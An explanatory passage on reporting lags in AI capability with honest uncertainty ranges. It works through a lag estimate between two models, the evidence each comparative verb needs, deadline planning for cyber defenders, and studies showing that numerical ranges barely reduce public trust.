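On the October 2026 edition of an index scaled like the ECI, Alder scores 163.8 ± 7.5 and Birch scores 153.6 ± 7.5. The difference is 10.2 points, with an interval of 7.2 to 13.2 from paired refits. We count closed models as having reached Birch's level when their trend line passed Birch's point estimate.

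The trend line rises by 15 ± 3 points a year, so 10.2 points correspond to 8.2 months. Fieller's method gives an interval of 5.5 to 11.5 months. Using Epoch's 5% rule instead, the same data would give a lag of about six months, so the sentence has to make clear which rule we used.

So far, the result applies only to this index. For a claim about capability in general, we need the other suites. Suppose three of them give lags of 5.1, 7.9 and 11.2 months:

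```
average of the four lags:   8.1 months
standard deviation:         2.5 months
standard error:             2.5 / √4 = 1.25 months
95% half-width:             3.18 × 1.25 = 4.0 months
interval:                   4.1 to 12.1 months
```

With only four results, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. Each suite's measurement error already contributes to the differences between the four lags, so we don't add the 5.5-to-11.5-month interval. The resulting interval still doesn't account for errors that affect all four suites in the same direction, such as contamination.

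Finally, we round. A tenth of a month is three days, which is meaningless in an interval eight months wide. The finished sentence, with the one that the point estimates alone would give, is:

| Basis | Sentence |
|---|---|
| All six steps | Averaged over the October 2026 edition of the index and three other test suites, Birch is an estimated 8 months (between 4 and 12) behind the trend line of closed models. |
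| Point estimates | Birch is 8.2 months behind closed models. |

The two sentences give nearly the same central figure, but they would lead readers to interpret new results differently. If another group reported a lag of six months the following week, readers of the short sentence might think that Birch had gained two months or that someone had made a mistake, while readers of the longer one would see that six months was within the range it gave.

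Claims about dates also need to state their uncertainty. By the point estimates, closed models reached Birch's level on February 8, 2026, but the full calculation supports only "around February 2026, and probably between October 2025 and June 2026".

### Choosing the verb

A verb can claim more than the numbers support, even in a sentence with a correct range.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
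| "A is ahead of B" | The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. |
| "A is slightly ahead of B" | The interval excludes zero but lies inside a margin chosen in advance. |
| "A is level with B" | The 90% interval for the difference lies inside that margin. |
| "A is not distinguishable from B" | The interval includes zero and also differences large enough to matter. |
| "B has caught up with A" | B meets a catch-up rule that the sentence states. |
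| "The gap is shrinking" | Both lags come from the same rule and edition, and the interval for the change excludes zero. |

Alder is ahead of Birch by this standard. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini "similar", but its published intervals support only "not distinguishable". The Decoder's headline used the verb "match", which means the same as "level with" and needs the same evidence.

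"Closes" can mean that a gap is shrinking or that it has gone. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) says in its text that the United States still leads in model capabilities. It also reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and had since fallen to ninth. K3 fell because American companies released stronger models, so the drop doesn't mean K3 got worse. We can't tell from either rank how many months behind K3 was.

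### "Decision-makers need one number"

Someone who has to set a budget or a deadline may need a single number instead of "between 4 and 12 months". They can have one, but it should depend on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse for them.

AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. Defenders should plan on the short end of the range, because preparing too late risks an attack, while preparing too early means spending some money sooner than necessary. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four months would have put comparable open-weight models in August, and a lag of seven months in November, so August was the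 safer deadline. AISI measured the lag of past models and says its result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so these dates are useful for planning but aren't forecasts.

We can also work out how far towards the short end to go. Suppose each month of being late costs k times as much as each month of being early, and let p be the chance that the capability arrives before the deadline. Moving the deadline one month later saves a month of early spending with probability 1 − p, and adds a month of lateness with probability p. The two effects balance when:

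```
k × p = 1 − p      so      p = 1 / (k + 1)
```

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the best deadline leaves a 10% chance that the capability arrives first. For Birch, that deadline is about six months, if we treat the interval as a probability distribution for the lag. Planning on four months, the lower end of the 95% interval, is best when being late is about 39 times as bad. That seems reasonable for a hospital or a power grid, but probably not for every small business.

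The long end of the range matters more to a company that wants to replace a closed model with Birch. If the company assumes Birch is four months behind and the true lag is twelve, it will get a weaker model than it planned for.

Sometimes nobody has said how large a gap needs to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without that threshold, a more precise estimate of the lead wouldn't settle the question. If the threshold were three months, even a range as wide as 4 to 12 months would show that the lead is large enough. If it were six months, the same range would leave the question open, although "8.2 months" on its own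 would appear to settle it.

### "Ranges make people trust the numbers less"

Researchers have tested this objection directly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a numerical range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average ratings were:

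| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant, but the verbal caveat lowered trust in both the number and the source. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

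In the BBC experiment, readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. The version with a range said that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Its readers considered the figure less certain than did readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they didn't trust it significantly less. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, this format gave the best results, so the finished sentence about Birch uses it.

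In the online experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as less certain, so "about four months" is a poor substitute for a range. In one experiment, the ± format lowered trust in the number, while a written-out range with the estimate did not. In the next experiment, neither format had a significant effect. Doubling or halving the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare the width with. It may therefore help to add that a lag of 4 to 12 months could be as short as a season or as long as a year.

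Later studies mostly support these findings. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about a COVID-19 statistic. Adding a range of 10% to 34% to an estimate of 17% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, found no significant loss of trust from adding a range.

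*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so there is less evidence about real organisations than the number of studies suggests.

People's existing beliefs may also affect how they respond to uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. A range around the American lead over China might therefore lose some trust among readers already sure of that lead. However, Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes towards immigration didn't change how people responded to uncertainty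 about migration figures. None of these studies tested claims about AI.

Publishers of capability indices have another reason to give ranges, which is that they regularly revise their scores. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a vaccine and heart inflammation, and then that new data had shown one. The authority lost less trust if it had mentioned uncertainty at the start.

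### Using wide intervals to deny a gap

Careless or motivated writers can also overstate uncertainty. We have good evidence that Birch is behind Alder, although we are unsure how far. The two models share most of their error, so we should use the paired interval for their difference, which is 7.2 to 13.2 points and excludes a tie. The range for the lag, 4 to 12 months, also excludes one. Birch's developer might still call the models "statistically tied" because Alder's interval (156.3 to 171.3) and Birch's (146.1 to 161.1) overlap by almost 5 points. The usual calculation for independent errors would seem to support this, since it gives a difference of 10.2 ± 10.6 points, which includes zero, but it ignores the shared error.

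If the publisher gives no paired interval, "probably ahead" is often the fairest wording. "No evidence of a lead" would be wrong if the estimates differ by 10 points and are likely to share errors.

METR makes a similar distinction for time horizons. Its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single models, but they are still too wide to say with much confidence whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 10% and 20% is about two weeks of progress.

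The long-run trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. METR notes that the trend's slope is about the same whether GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Even the lower end of Claude Opus 4.5's very wide interval is about 2,000 times three seconds.
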